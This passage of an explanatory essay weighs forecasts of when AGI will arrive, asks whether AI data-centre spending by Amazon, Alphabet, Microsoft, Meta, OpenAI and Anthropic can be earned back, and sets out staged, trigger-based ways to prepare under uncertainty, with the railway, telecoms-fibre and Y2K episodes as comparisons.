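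Erdil's doubt makes sense because researchers need experiments as well as ideas. An AI company could have a million brilliant AI researchers and still have to wait for chips to run their tests. How much that matters depends on how well extra labour can replace experiments. The table compares two assumptions, which give very different speed-ups, with computing power held fixed and labour and experiments treated as equally important. In the middle column, extra labour can partly replace experiments, as in the formula Cotra used. In the right-hand column it mostly can't, and the speed-up is 2*L*/(*L* + 1), where *L* is the increase in labour.

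| Increase in research labour | Speed-up of algorithms if labour can partly replace experiments | Speed-up if it mostly can't |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

The evidence from Anthropic doesn't clearly favour either column. Its staff say AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If algorithms and computing power each provide half of progress, the middle column implies that overall progress has sped up by a factor of about 2.2, close to METR's estimate of 2. The right-hand column implies a factor of about 1.4, which is Toby Ord's estimate. If the middle column is right, the acceleration has barely begun, but if the right-hand column is right, it is nearly over unless Anthropic buys many more chips.

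Erdil has also argued that more obstacles will appear as AI gets better, because people tend not to notice which abilities a job needs until a machine tries to do it without them. Driverless cars are an example. On this view, AI may become good at mathematics well before it has common sense or can carry out long plans.

Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. He concedes Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful new questions, but notes that it solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. He thinks such a system is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because companies care much more about whether a method makes training more efficient than about why it does. He cites a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining ideas that already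 existed.

Patel still has his older doubts about current models. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic abilities to learn. He and Kokotajlo expect automated research to fix these weaknesses quickly, but for someone like Erdil, they are one reason to doubt that AI can fully automate the research.

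Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. In a previous interview with Patel, he expected full automation in 2045 or later and didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he recalls that in 2023 his forecast, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's differed by a factor of about three from one person to the next. He and Kokotajlo are still far apart, with Kokotajlo now expecting to wait about a year and Erdil about 14. But Erdil still expects AI to keep advancing. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

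### The case that AGI by 2032 is nearly impossible

Some sceptics are much more sceptical than Erdil. According to an argument that circulated in late 2025, the chance of AGI within seven years is below 0.1%. Under its demanding definition, AGI must think, plan and learn as people do, and must need no more examples than a person to learn something new.

Several of the argument's premises were reasonable in 2025 but have since failed. One was that language models had never made a new discovery and mathematicians only used them to search the literature. AI has now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician at Anthropic worked with Claude to produce 17 million lines of code for a proof checker, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Another premise,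 that AI was not quickly getting better at acting on its own, doesn't fit the recent progress of OpenAI's agents. The argument also cited METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, but that effect has probably reversed.

Other premises have held up better. Tests still favour work that a computer can grade, and AI has had no large effect on total output or employment. AI also still needs far more examples than a person does to learn most things.

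That last weakness matters less under a looser definition. A machine that is fast enough and cheap enough to run can do a job without learning it the way a person would. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, far more than any human needs to learn to drive, yet they carry passengers. It is much less clear whether AI could do *every* job that way, because some jobs consist largely of dealing with things nobody has seen before.

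The argument also relied on the assumption that AGI needs a new approach, which would take more than seven years to develop from scratch. Language models went from an obscure research topic in 2018 to gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad seven years later, but those seven years didn't produce AGI. Together, these facts support a wide range of dates much better than they support the 0.1% estimate.

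That figure is the weakest part of the case. By Laplace's rule, 70 years of failure leave about a 9% chance of success in the next seven. To lower that to 0.1%, a sceptic needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely if AGI is far away as if it is near. If the sceptic uses the version with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the evidence still has to be about 40 times as likely. Weak employment figures and clumsy agents are not nearly strong enough evidence for that.

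### Do financial markets know better?

Some people argue that investors would already have noticed if transformative AI were close. The economist Tyler Cowen asks people who expect a catastrophe why they don't short the market (bet that share prices will fall). The argument was still current in October 2026, when Shapira discussed it in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

The challenge is fairly weak when applied to shares. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no use for the winnings, and someone who expects a boom would lose money on the bet. Ordinary share prices can also be consistent with a pessimist's forecast. A simple formula values a company at 1/(*r* + *h* − *g*) times its yearly earnings, where *r* is the return investors want, *h* is the yearly chance that everything ends and *g* is the growth of earnings. The company is worth 20 times its earnings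 if *r* is 8%, *h* is zero and *g* is 3%, and also if *r* is 5% and both *h* and *g* are 10%. Shapira, who thinks the risk of disaster is high, also got 20 in his own valuation.

Interest rates are a better test, and Shapira discusses them under the heading "Where Cowen Has Me". The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, would save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates after inflation. In the standard formula, the rate is *ρ* + *γg*, where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their spending, and *γ* is how quickly extra spending loses its value to them. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and *g* at 2%, the rate is 3%.

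Someone who expects AGI soon can also profit from that belief by borrowing at a fixed rate today. They gain as soon as other investors change their minds and rates rise, so they don't have to survive a catastrophe or wait for AGI. Long-term rates have not jumped, so apparently few large investors are making that bet.

How much this should worry an enthusiast depends on the probability in question. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 30% a year five years from now. With the same *ρ* and *γ*, investors would want about 15% a year on a ten-year loan if they were certain of the jump, about 7.3% if they thought it 50% likely, and about 4.5% if they thought it 20% likely. The effect shrinks quickly as the probability falls because lenders care most about being repaid in the futures where they are still poor. At 20%, rates would rise by about a point and a half, which is hard to detect when government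 borrowing and central banks also move rates. The bond market is therefore decent evidence against near-certainty but can't rule out a 20% chance.

There are other reasons for caution. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. Investors can also be slow to react. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, weeks after the new coronavirus had begun to spread between countries. Bond traders have also seen no more of the evidence Anthropic redacted than anyone else outside the company.

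## Will the money being spent on AI be earned back?

Some of the money will probably be earned back, but AI would have to earn several times its present revenue to pay for the data centres now under construction. This is a separate question from whether AGI is near. Railways and fibre-optic cables worked, but many people lost money on them, and investors could lose money on AI even if it transforms the economy.

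### What companies are spending

Four companies do most of the building. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports their planned capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) for 2026: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, or a little over 2% of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad. In 2025 the total was about $410 billion.

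They have promised much more for later years. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion for these four companies and Oracle. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and the whole group is borrowing heavily. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond sales to more than double this year to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. Counting chipmakers and data-centre operators, the sector borrows more in a year than most governments, including Britain's, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing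 financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

These totals overlap, so adding them up would count some of the same data centres twice. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay Amazon and Google for computing power, and those companies will use the money to pay for data centres they have promised to build.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) summarise them. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks, including those in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing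 debut*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Revenue at a yearly rate | About $68 billion (third quarter times four) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Losses | Operating loss of $0.57 billion in the third quarter | Expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 |
| Cash | $131.8 billion before the listing | About $130 billion |
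| Valuation | $1.1 trillion at the listing price, or $1.5 trillion if all options and similar rights become shares | $1.25 trillion, sought in its current funding round |

Anthropic is close to covering its costs. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year looks alarming, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money with notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and as the shares became more valuable, so did the notes. No cash left the company. In the first half of the year its operations actually brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*

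Anthropic's revenue is growing very fast, but the growth is slowing. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then rose by 47% in the third. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company told investors, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates."

Anthropic needs to keep growing because it has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the present rate. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by about 70% to cover that, with nothing left for staff. At the third quarter's growth rate, it would reach that level within two quarters, but if growth stopped, it would fall far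 short of the commitments.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and Jacobs cites in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The direct cost of serving customers was $7.5 billion, so OpenAI made money on that part of the business. But it spent $19.18 billion on research and development, which it can't easily cut while its rivals keep improving.

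OpenAI's revenue has been flat for about two months and is roughly 20% below the company's target. Some early users disliked GPT-6.2, and Google and Anthropic are competing hard for customers. OpenAI replies that its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and its advertising is growing fast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives unverified projections in which the company uses up another $40 billion in 2027. At that pace, its present cash would last about three years.

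### How much revenue would be enough?

A company that buys a data centre has to recover the price and also give investors the return they could have had elsewhere, which is called the cost of capital. The sum works like a loan repaid in equal instalments. If the company spends *P* on assets that last *n* years, and the cost of capital is *r*, it needs this much each year:

yearly cost = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

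Earning back $740 billion over five years with a 10% annual return takes about $195 billion a year. Companies also have to pay for electricity and staff. If they keep 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs, they need about $325 billion (195/0.6) of extra revenue every year for five years to earn back the spending of 2026 alone.

The result depends a lot on how long the assets last and how much of the revenue the companies keep. Each cell shows the extra yearly revenue they would need.

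| Life of the assets | Keep 40% of revenue | Keep 60% | Keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $744 billion | $496 billion | $372 billion |
| 5 years | $488 billion | $325 billion | $244 billion |
| 8 years | $347 billion | $231 billion | $173 billion |

The cost of capital matters less. At 12% instead of 10%, the $325 billion becomes $342 billion.

Nobody outside the companies knows the right margin. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic kept about 44% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. But those costs include rent for chips, which is how data centre owners recover their spending, so the margin before paying for chips must be higher than 44%. A reasonable guess seems to be 60%.

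The simple sum overstates the revenue needed in one respect, because buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. Microsoft has said that about two-thirds of its recent capital spending went on short-lived equipment. If that holds for all four companies and the rest lasts 20 years, the revenue they need falls from $325 billion to about $265 billion. Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. If a quarter of the total is unrelated, the revenue needed falls further, to about $200 billion.

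In another respect, the calculation understates the revenue needed, because each year's spending adds to the bill. By the same method, the $410 billion spent in 2025 needs about $180 billion of revenue a year, bringing the total for the two years' spending to about $505 billion a year. If the companies spent $740 billion every year, they would eventually be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once and would need about $1.6 trillion of revenue a year.

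OpenAI and Anthropic together now sell at a rate of about $118 billion a year. Total AI revenue is higher, because Microsoft also sells AI products and Google and Meta use AI to sell more advertising. Amazon's income from renting chips to Anthropic doesn't add to the total, since it comes out of what Anthropic's customers pay. AI revenue therefore probably has to grow several times over to justify the spending so far. That is demanding but not absurd, given that Anthropic alone sold more than 12 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as a year earlier, but $1.6 trillion would be much harder to reach.

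### How a useful technology can lose money

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. This needn't reduce a chip owner's revenue, because much of the drop comes from better software that gets more work out of the same hardware. Suppose the price of an answer falls 13-fold while a chip becomes able to produce 13 times as many answers. If customers buy them all, the chip earns as much as before. If it can produce only five times as many, or customers buy only five times as many, its revenue falls by 62%.

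A decline like that reduces total earnings most when it comes early. If the earnings from the 2026 spending shrank by 30% a year instead of staying level, they would have to start at about $330 billion, rather than $195 billion, to recover the same money. At a 60% margin, that requires $550 billion of revenue in the first year.

Competition could push prices down further. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on some models, and shares in the Chinese developer Minimax jumped almost 50% this week after it released a new model, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Amazon has just released its first open model, which anyone can download and run. Many firms can offer the same open model, so competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of computing. This competition is a bigger threat to OpenAI and Anthropic than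 to the owners of data centres, who get paid whichever model their customers run.

Chips may also become worthless before they wear out. For example, if an old chip uses 40 cents of electricity an hour and newer chips push the going rate for its work from a dollar an hour to 30 cents, the owner loses money by running it, even if it works perfectly. The companies disagree about how soon this will happen. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was changing so fast, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years. So far the shorter estimates look too pessimistic, since customers were still renting Nvidia's 2020 chips five years later, though there was a shortage at the time.

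### Suppliers that finance their customers

When Anthropic listed, it raised $81.3 billion from the public, slightly less than the $85.7 billion that SpaceX eventually raised from its June listing. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six make chips or sell computing power, so some of their money will come back to them as sales.

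Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. This can still be good business, because the chipmaker has in effect accepted shares instead of cash and will gain if the AI company finds customers. But if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its future sales to that company.

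Anthropic's revenue is not mainly of this kind. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with it in the year to September. Nvidia's guarantees of other companies' obligations cause more concern, and Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" behind much of the industry.

On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and also warned that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others. One reason, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, is that a separate company often borrows the money to build a data centre, while a big cloud company promises to rent it or to cover the lenders' losses. The debt doesn't appear in the cloud company's accounts, but the promise is just as binding.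 The Bank estimates that the big cloud companies' debts and promises of this kind total more than $4 trillion. If investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue, lenders could start to doubt many of these promises at once.

The Bank credits AI investment with supporting global growth, and found that the recent turmoil in AI shares had done little harm elsewhere. It did not forecast a crash. It also suspects that AI companies' demand for capital is helping to push up interest rates around the world. This makes interest rates a less reliable test of whether investors expect AGI, because heavy borrowing can raise rates even if no investor expects it.

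### This autumn's share prices

The technology-heavy US Nasdaq index fell 13.6% between 29 October and 20 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Scandal, Bubble Fears, And A Nearly 14% Drop In Nasdaq* (2026). A leadership crisis at Nvidia set off the fall, but investors were also worried about circular financing and weak returns. Nvidia's shares then rose 31% in one day when its chief executive came back, and fell more than 5% the next. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell below the $83 listing price within a week, and had recovered to $110.76 by 1 December, as The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reports.

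On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.36%. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the fall to reports that Nvidia would delay its quarterly accounts and that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, and the data-centre company CoreWeave lost 12%. Anthropic's shares hardly moved and were still 45% above their listing price.

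A share price that can rise 31% in a day because of who runs the company is a poor guide to what AI will earn over ten years. The differences between companies are more informative. On 4 December, investors seemed to be losing more confidence in OpenAI and the firms that depend on it than in AI as a whole.

American shares don't look especially expensive by the usual measure. Companies in the S&P 500 trade at about 17 times their expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023, compared with around 25 times at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. But the AI boom may be inflating those earnings. When Meta buys a billion dollars' worth of chips, Nvidia counts its profit on the sale at once, while Meta spreads the cost over several years. Total profits therefore rise while the spending grows, and would fall if it stopped. Goldman Sachs, quoted by NDTV Profit, says the key question of this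 cycle is whether these profits will last.

### The case for the investors

The best evidence for the optimists is how much more existing customers are buying. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), meaning customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much. Businesses rarely increase their spending that much on a product that disappoints them. However, some of the revenue comes from rival developers who use Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice Anthropic is trying to stop. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said how much revenue comes from these developers.

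The sums are also less daunting compared with American wages and salaries. These total more than $12 trillion a year, and $325 billion is under 3% of that. Even the early chatbots saved their Danish users about 3% of their working time, though only in some occupations. Customers won't pay as much as AI saves them, so it would have to be worth perhaps twice what it costs them. That seems quite achievable for the agents of 2026.

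Some professional investors agree. BlackRock's research arm raised its rating of American shares after the November falls. Business Today's *Nasdaq falls as Nvidia slides over 7%, AI stocks retreat* reports that Mark Haefele of UBS cited rising usage and demand for computing power, but expected companies that depend on debt to do worse than those with strong finances. Both firms make money when clients invest, so their optimism is only modest evidence.

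Even an investment that will probably lose money can be worth making. One with a 20% chance of returning ten times the money invested and an 80% chance of losing 70% of it returns an average of $2.24 per dollar. But it is hard to see how today's buyers could make ten times their money. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.6 trillion on 4 December, and ten times that is more than twice the highest value Nvidia has ever reached. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, justifying the December price would take about $570–740 billion. Investors who pay that price need AI to become one of the largest industries in the world within four years and Anthropic to keep a large share of it.

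### Railways and fibre-optic cables

Britain went through a railway mania in the 1840s. Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of new line between 1844 and 1847, and spending on construction peaked at about 7% of national income. Investors could buy a share for a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it, so many had promised money they didn't have. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850.

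Companies never built about a third of the authorised lines, but the network still grew from around 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and passenger numbers roughly tripled. Trains still run on many of the lines they did build. The railways did for the country what their promoters had said they would, but they did not do the same for shareholders.

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a closer parallel, because it rested on a forecast of exponential growth. People in the industry often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would be nearly 13-fold growth a year. That had been roughly true for a short time in the mid-1990s. But *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, by the researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, found that by 1998 traffic was only about doubling each year. A company that relied on the industry's claim would have planned for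 traffic to grow about 160-fold over two years, when the actual rate would produce only about fourfold growth.

Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colours of light down a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Prices collapsed, and by most estimates less than 5% of the new fibre was in use in 2002. Equipment makers had been lending to their own customers. Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans, and one of the largest borrowers, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001. Global Crossing, once worth more than $47 billion, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought most of it for $250 million. The Nasdaq fell 78% from its peak and took 15 years to recover.

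The same thing could happen with AI, because better software lets existing chips do more, much as coloured light let existing fibre carry more data. The clearest difference is that the data centres are full. In the third quarter Anthropic had to pay well above its normal rates for $5 billion of extra computing power at short notice, whereas nobody was paying extra for fibre in 2001. But shortages encourage everyone to build at once, so a shortage in 2026 could still be followed by a glut in 2028.

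### Would the public keep anything?

Video streaming and cloud computing grew by using fibre that bankrupt companies had laid. AI chips would be much less useful to later businesses. If two-thirds of the $740 billion goes on equipment that lasts five years, nearly $500 billion worth of equipment will be obsolete by the early 2030s. Longer-lasting assets also help investors by giving them time to wait for customers. Spread over 30 years, $740 billion costs about $78 billion a year, compared with $195 billion a year over five.

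The remaining third would last. New owners could fill the buildings with better chips, and the power connections would be valuable to almost any industry. The knowledge would survive too. Open models would still be free to download, researchers would still know how to train better ones, and any proof of the Riemann hypothesis would remain valid even if the company that paid for it went bankrupt.

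A crash would probably slow AI progress, though perhaps not immediately, because each generation of models has needed more computing power than the one before. Anthropic has about $239 billion, counting what it raised in November, and OpenAI has about $130 billion, so both could keep training new models for a while even without new investment. Their spending commitments would use up that money faster than the totals suggest, and their cloud suppliers might run short of funds first. A crash in 2027 would therefore weaken forecasts of AGI in 2029 or 2030 more than forecasts of AGI in 2027, because the later forecasts assume that somebody will keep paying for larger data centres until then.

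## How should one act when the forecasts may be wrong?

People can make sensible decisions about AI without knowing when AGI will arrive. They need a rough idea of how likely it is, how bad it would be to prepare unnecessarily or to be unprepared if it comes, and how easily they could change course later.

| Who decides | Cost of preparing if AGI doesn't come soon | Cost of not preparing if it does |
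|---|---|---|
| Investors | Losses on shares and data centres bought for a boom | Missed gains, and losses on firms that AI replaces |
| Governments | Wasted money, and rules that block useful products | Dangerous systems without safeguards, and sudden unemployment |
| Charitable funders | Less money for people who need help now | Grants that come too late to matter |
| Workers | Time and pay lost leaving a job that survives | Losing a job with no savings or other skills |
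| Students | An abandoned degree and lower earnings | Years and debt spent on a qualification that employers no longer want |

The people who make the mistake often don't suffer the consequences. If a government neglects unemployment insurance, for example, the workers who lose their jobs suffer far more than the ministers do.

A common argument for preparing early is that being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will still have useful experts and ways to test AI. But premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and the harm from overpreparing is easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented.

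### When preparation is worth the cost

A simple rule compares the cost of preparing with the loss it would avoid on average. Prepare if:

probability of the loss × share of the loss prevented × size of the loss > cost

Suppose a $10 billion programme would prevent 5% of a $2 trillion loss. It would save $100 billion if the loss occurred, so its expected savings exceed its cost when the probability of the loss is above 10%. That threshold depends heavily on how well the programme works.

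| Share of the $2 trillion loss prevented | Probability above which $10 billion is worth spending |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.5% |

Much of the public argument is about the probability, but people may know even less about what share of the harm the programme would prevent. The threshold also falls if the programme is useful without AGI. If its improvements to ordinary computer security are worth $5 billion, its net cost falls from $10 billion to $5 billion and the threshold falls from 10% to 5%.

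The probability in the rule is the chance of the loss, which is lower than the chance of AGI because AGI might arrive without causing it. The programme also has to be ready before the loss occurs, so a programme that takes three years to build does nothing about a loss next year.

### Agreeing on an action but not on a date

Suppose one person gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within a few years and another gives it 20%, and both think an early arrival would have a 40% chance of causing the $2 trillion loss. The first person then puts the probability of the loss at 24% and the second at 8%. A programme that would prevent 5% of the loss is worth $24 billion to the first and $8 billion to the second. They would disagree about paying $10 billion for it, but both would pay $5 billion and neither would pay $30 billion, so at those prices they can agree without settling when AGI will arrive.

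Williams leans towards the sceptics but thinks the chance that the enthusiasts are right "should weigh heavily on collective decision making". Marcus thinks forecasts of imminent AGI are badly wrong, but still wants much more work on safety because even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot" of time.

People who share a forecast can also disagree about what to do. A venture capitalist may accept a risk that a security official won't, because the investor can lose only the money invested.

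### Committing in stages

When a decision is hard to reverse, it often helps to spend a little first and use what you learn to decide whether to spend more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a small trial or wait. Tewari is a venture investor, but readers can easily check the logic with invented numbers.

Suppose the system costs $10 million. In a year the firm will learn whether AI has become good enough to make the system worth $18 million. If it hasn't, the system will be worth $4 million. The two outcomes are equally likely.

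- If the firm commits now, it gains $1 million on average (half of 18 plus half of 4, minus 10).
- If it waits and buys only after good news, it gains $4 million on average (half of 18 − 10).
- If it runs a $1 million trial that teaches its staff enough to make the system worth a quarter more, it gains $5.25 million on average (half of 22.5 − 10, minus 1).

Greater uncertainty makes waiting even more valuable. If the possible values are $22 million and nothing, committing now still gains $1 million on average, but waiting gains $6 million. However, a trial is worse than waiting if the firm learns nothing from it. The example also leaves out what the system would earn in its first year. If that were $5 million, the firm in the original example should commit now.

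Tewari also notes that not every plan with several steps is a real option. To qualify, the plan must let the decision-maker stop, limit the losses, and leave a real choice for later. A government that announces a "pilot" but would be too embarrassed to cancel it has already committed to the plan.

Waiting for better evidence is dangerous when the harm could come first. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that in climate policy, waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate could tip quickly. With AI, researchers learn a lot each month, but an intelligence explosion could also take only months, so neither case fits neatly.

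One compromise is to limit the speed of development and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a proof by Koh and Sanguanmoo that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee while people are still learning about a technology's dangers. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) similarly argues that restraint now preserves the option of halting later. It also calls the 2023 open letter for a pause in large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. But hindsight is a harsh test, because a precaution worth taking against a 10% risk will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

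### Choosing the triggers

A staged plan works better if people decide in advance what would make them do more or less. Otherwise they can explain away whatever happens. Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. In August, Anthropic estimated that about a quarter of its own AI research was automated.

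A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose a government worries about AI that can complete a year-long project, or about 2,000 hours of work, and needs 18 months to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times in those 18 months, growing 32-fold. The government therefore has to start preparing by the time the horizon reaches about 62 hours. METR's current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so the government would need a better measure or an earlier trigger.

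Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but policy didn't change dramatically after any of them, and experts often disagree about what a result means. Even a numerical threshold can be disputed, as happened over whether Anthropic's progress had doubled by August. A sensible compromise is to decide in advance what to look for and set a deadline for reviewing the plan, but leave the response open.

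### An investor and a government

Suppose a fund is considering a $90 million investment in a data-centre company. The company has a 40% chance of tripling in value and a 60% chance of losing 80% of it. Investing the full amount now would earn $28.8 million on average but could lose $72 million.

The fund could instead invest $30 million now and the other $60 million in a year if customers have filled the data centre. If a full data centre meant that the company would succeed, and its shares cost 50% more by then, the average gain would be $33.6 million and the largest loss only $24 million. If the share price had doubled, the average gain would be $21.6 million. Investing in stages reduces the risk, but investors often have to pay more once the good news is public.

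The trigger should be hard for the company to produce by itself. Rent from customers without financing from a chip supplier is better evidence than a press release about future orders, especially when AI revenue must grow several-fold to repay current spending.

Governments have more kinds of decisions to make. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each decision to the evidence relevant to it. The table applies their framework, but some of its triggers are invented.

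| Area | Start now | Do more if | Do less if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Hire people who can test models before release | A model gives testers real help with a serious attack | Repeated tests find no practical help for attackers |
| Research and skills | Fund both steadily | Promising projects lack money | Projects produce little, whatever the AGI forecasts |
| Jobs | Pass laws and build payment systems for larger unemployment benefits | Employment or wages fall in exposed occupations | AI spreads widely with few job losses |

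AI models need security measures before they become popular products, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Governments can wait for employment figures before increasing benefits, but they need to start building the system that pays them earlier, since that may take years.

Students and workers can use the same approach on a smaller scale. A student who expects AGI in 2027 could take a year's leave to work at an AI company, if the university will hold their place. If AGI doesn't come, the student will have lost much less than by dropping out.

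### The year-2000 bug

The year-2000 bug, or Y2K, is the best-known recent case of expensive preparation for a computer disaster. Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s, people feared that payrolls, power supplies and lifts would fail on 1 January 2000. The world spent an estimated $300 billion (The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*) to $500 billion on prevention, and very little went wrong.

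*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the roughly $100 billion America spent preparing for Y2K had been necessary. Faults still occurred after the repairs, including delayed Medicare payments and problems with a spy satellite. The work also led many organisations to replace old systems and list their equipment properly for the first time.

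Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and some authorities advised travellers to stay away, but Italy had no serious trouble. Most small businesses that had done nothing had no serious trouble either. Quiggin thinks organisations should have repaired only their critical systems in advance and fixed other systems only if they failed.

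Defenders reply that software patches others had paid for protected people who hadn't prepared. The Senate committee adds that countries did more work in the last two months than outsiders realised, and that their backup plans worked well. Quiggin asks why, if relying on other people's patches was so easy, Australia didn't do as Italy did instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. That is a good question about Australia's spending, but not everyone could have relied on other people's patches, because someone had to write them first.

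Neither side is neutral, since the committee had spent two years urging people to prepare and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen. It seems likely that repairing critical systems was worthwhile and that much of the other spending wasn't. Nobody can be sure, because neither government seriously compared the costs with the benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

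Committing to Y2K repairs in stages would probably have saved money. Consultants had expected about 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, but no critical systems failed that year. Tests late in 1999 put the failure rate of chips built into equipment at 0.001%, well below the 2–3% forecast earlier. These were good reasons to stop checking minor systems, but managers had little incentive to stop because, as Quiggin explains, anyone who argued for less work would get little credit for being right and a lot of blame for being wrong. He suggests officially assigning someone to argue against the consensus.

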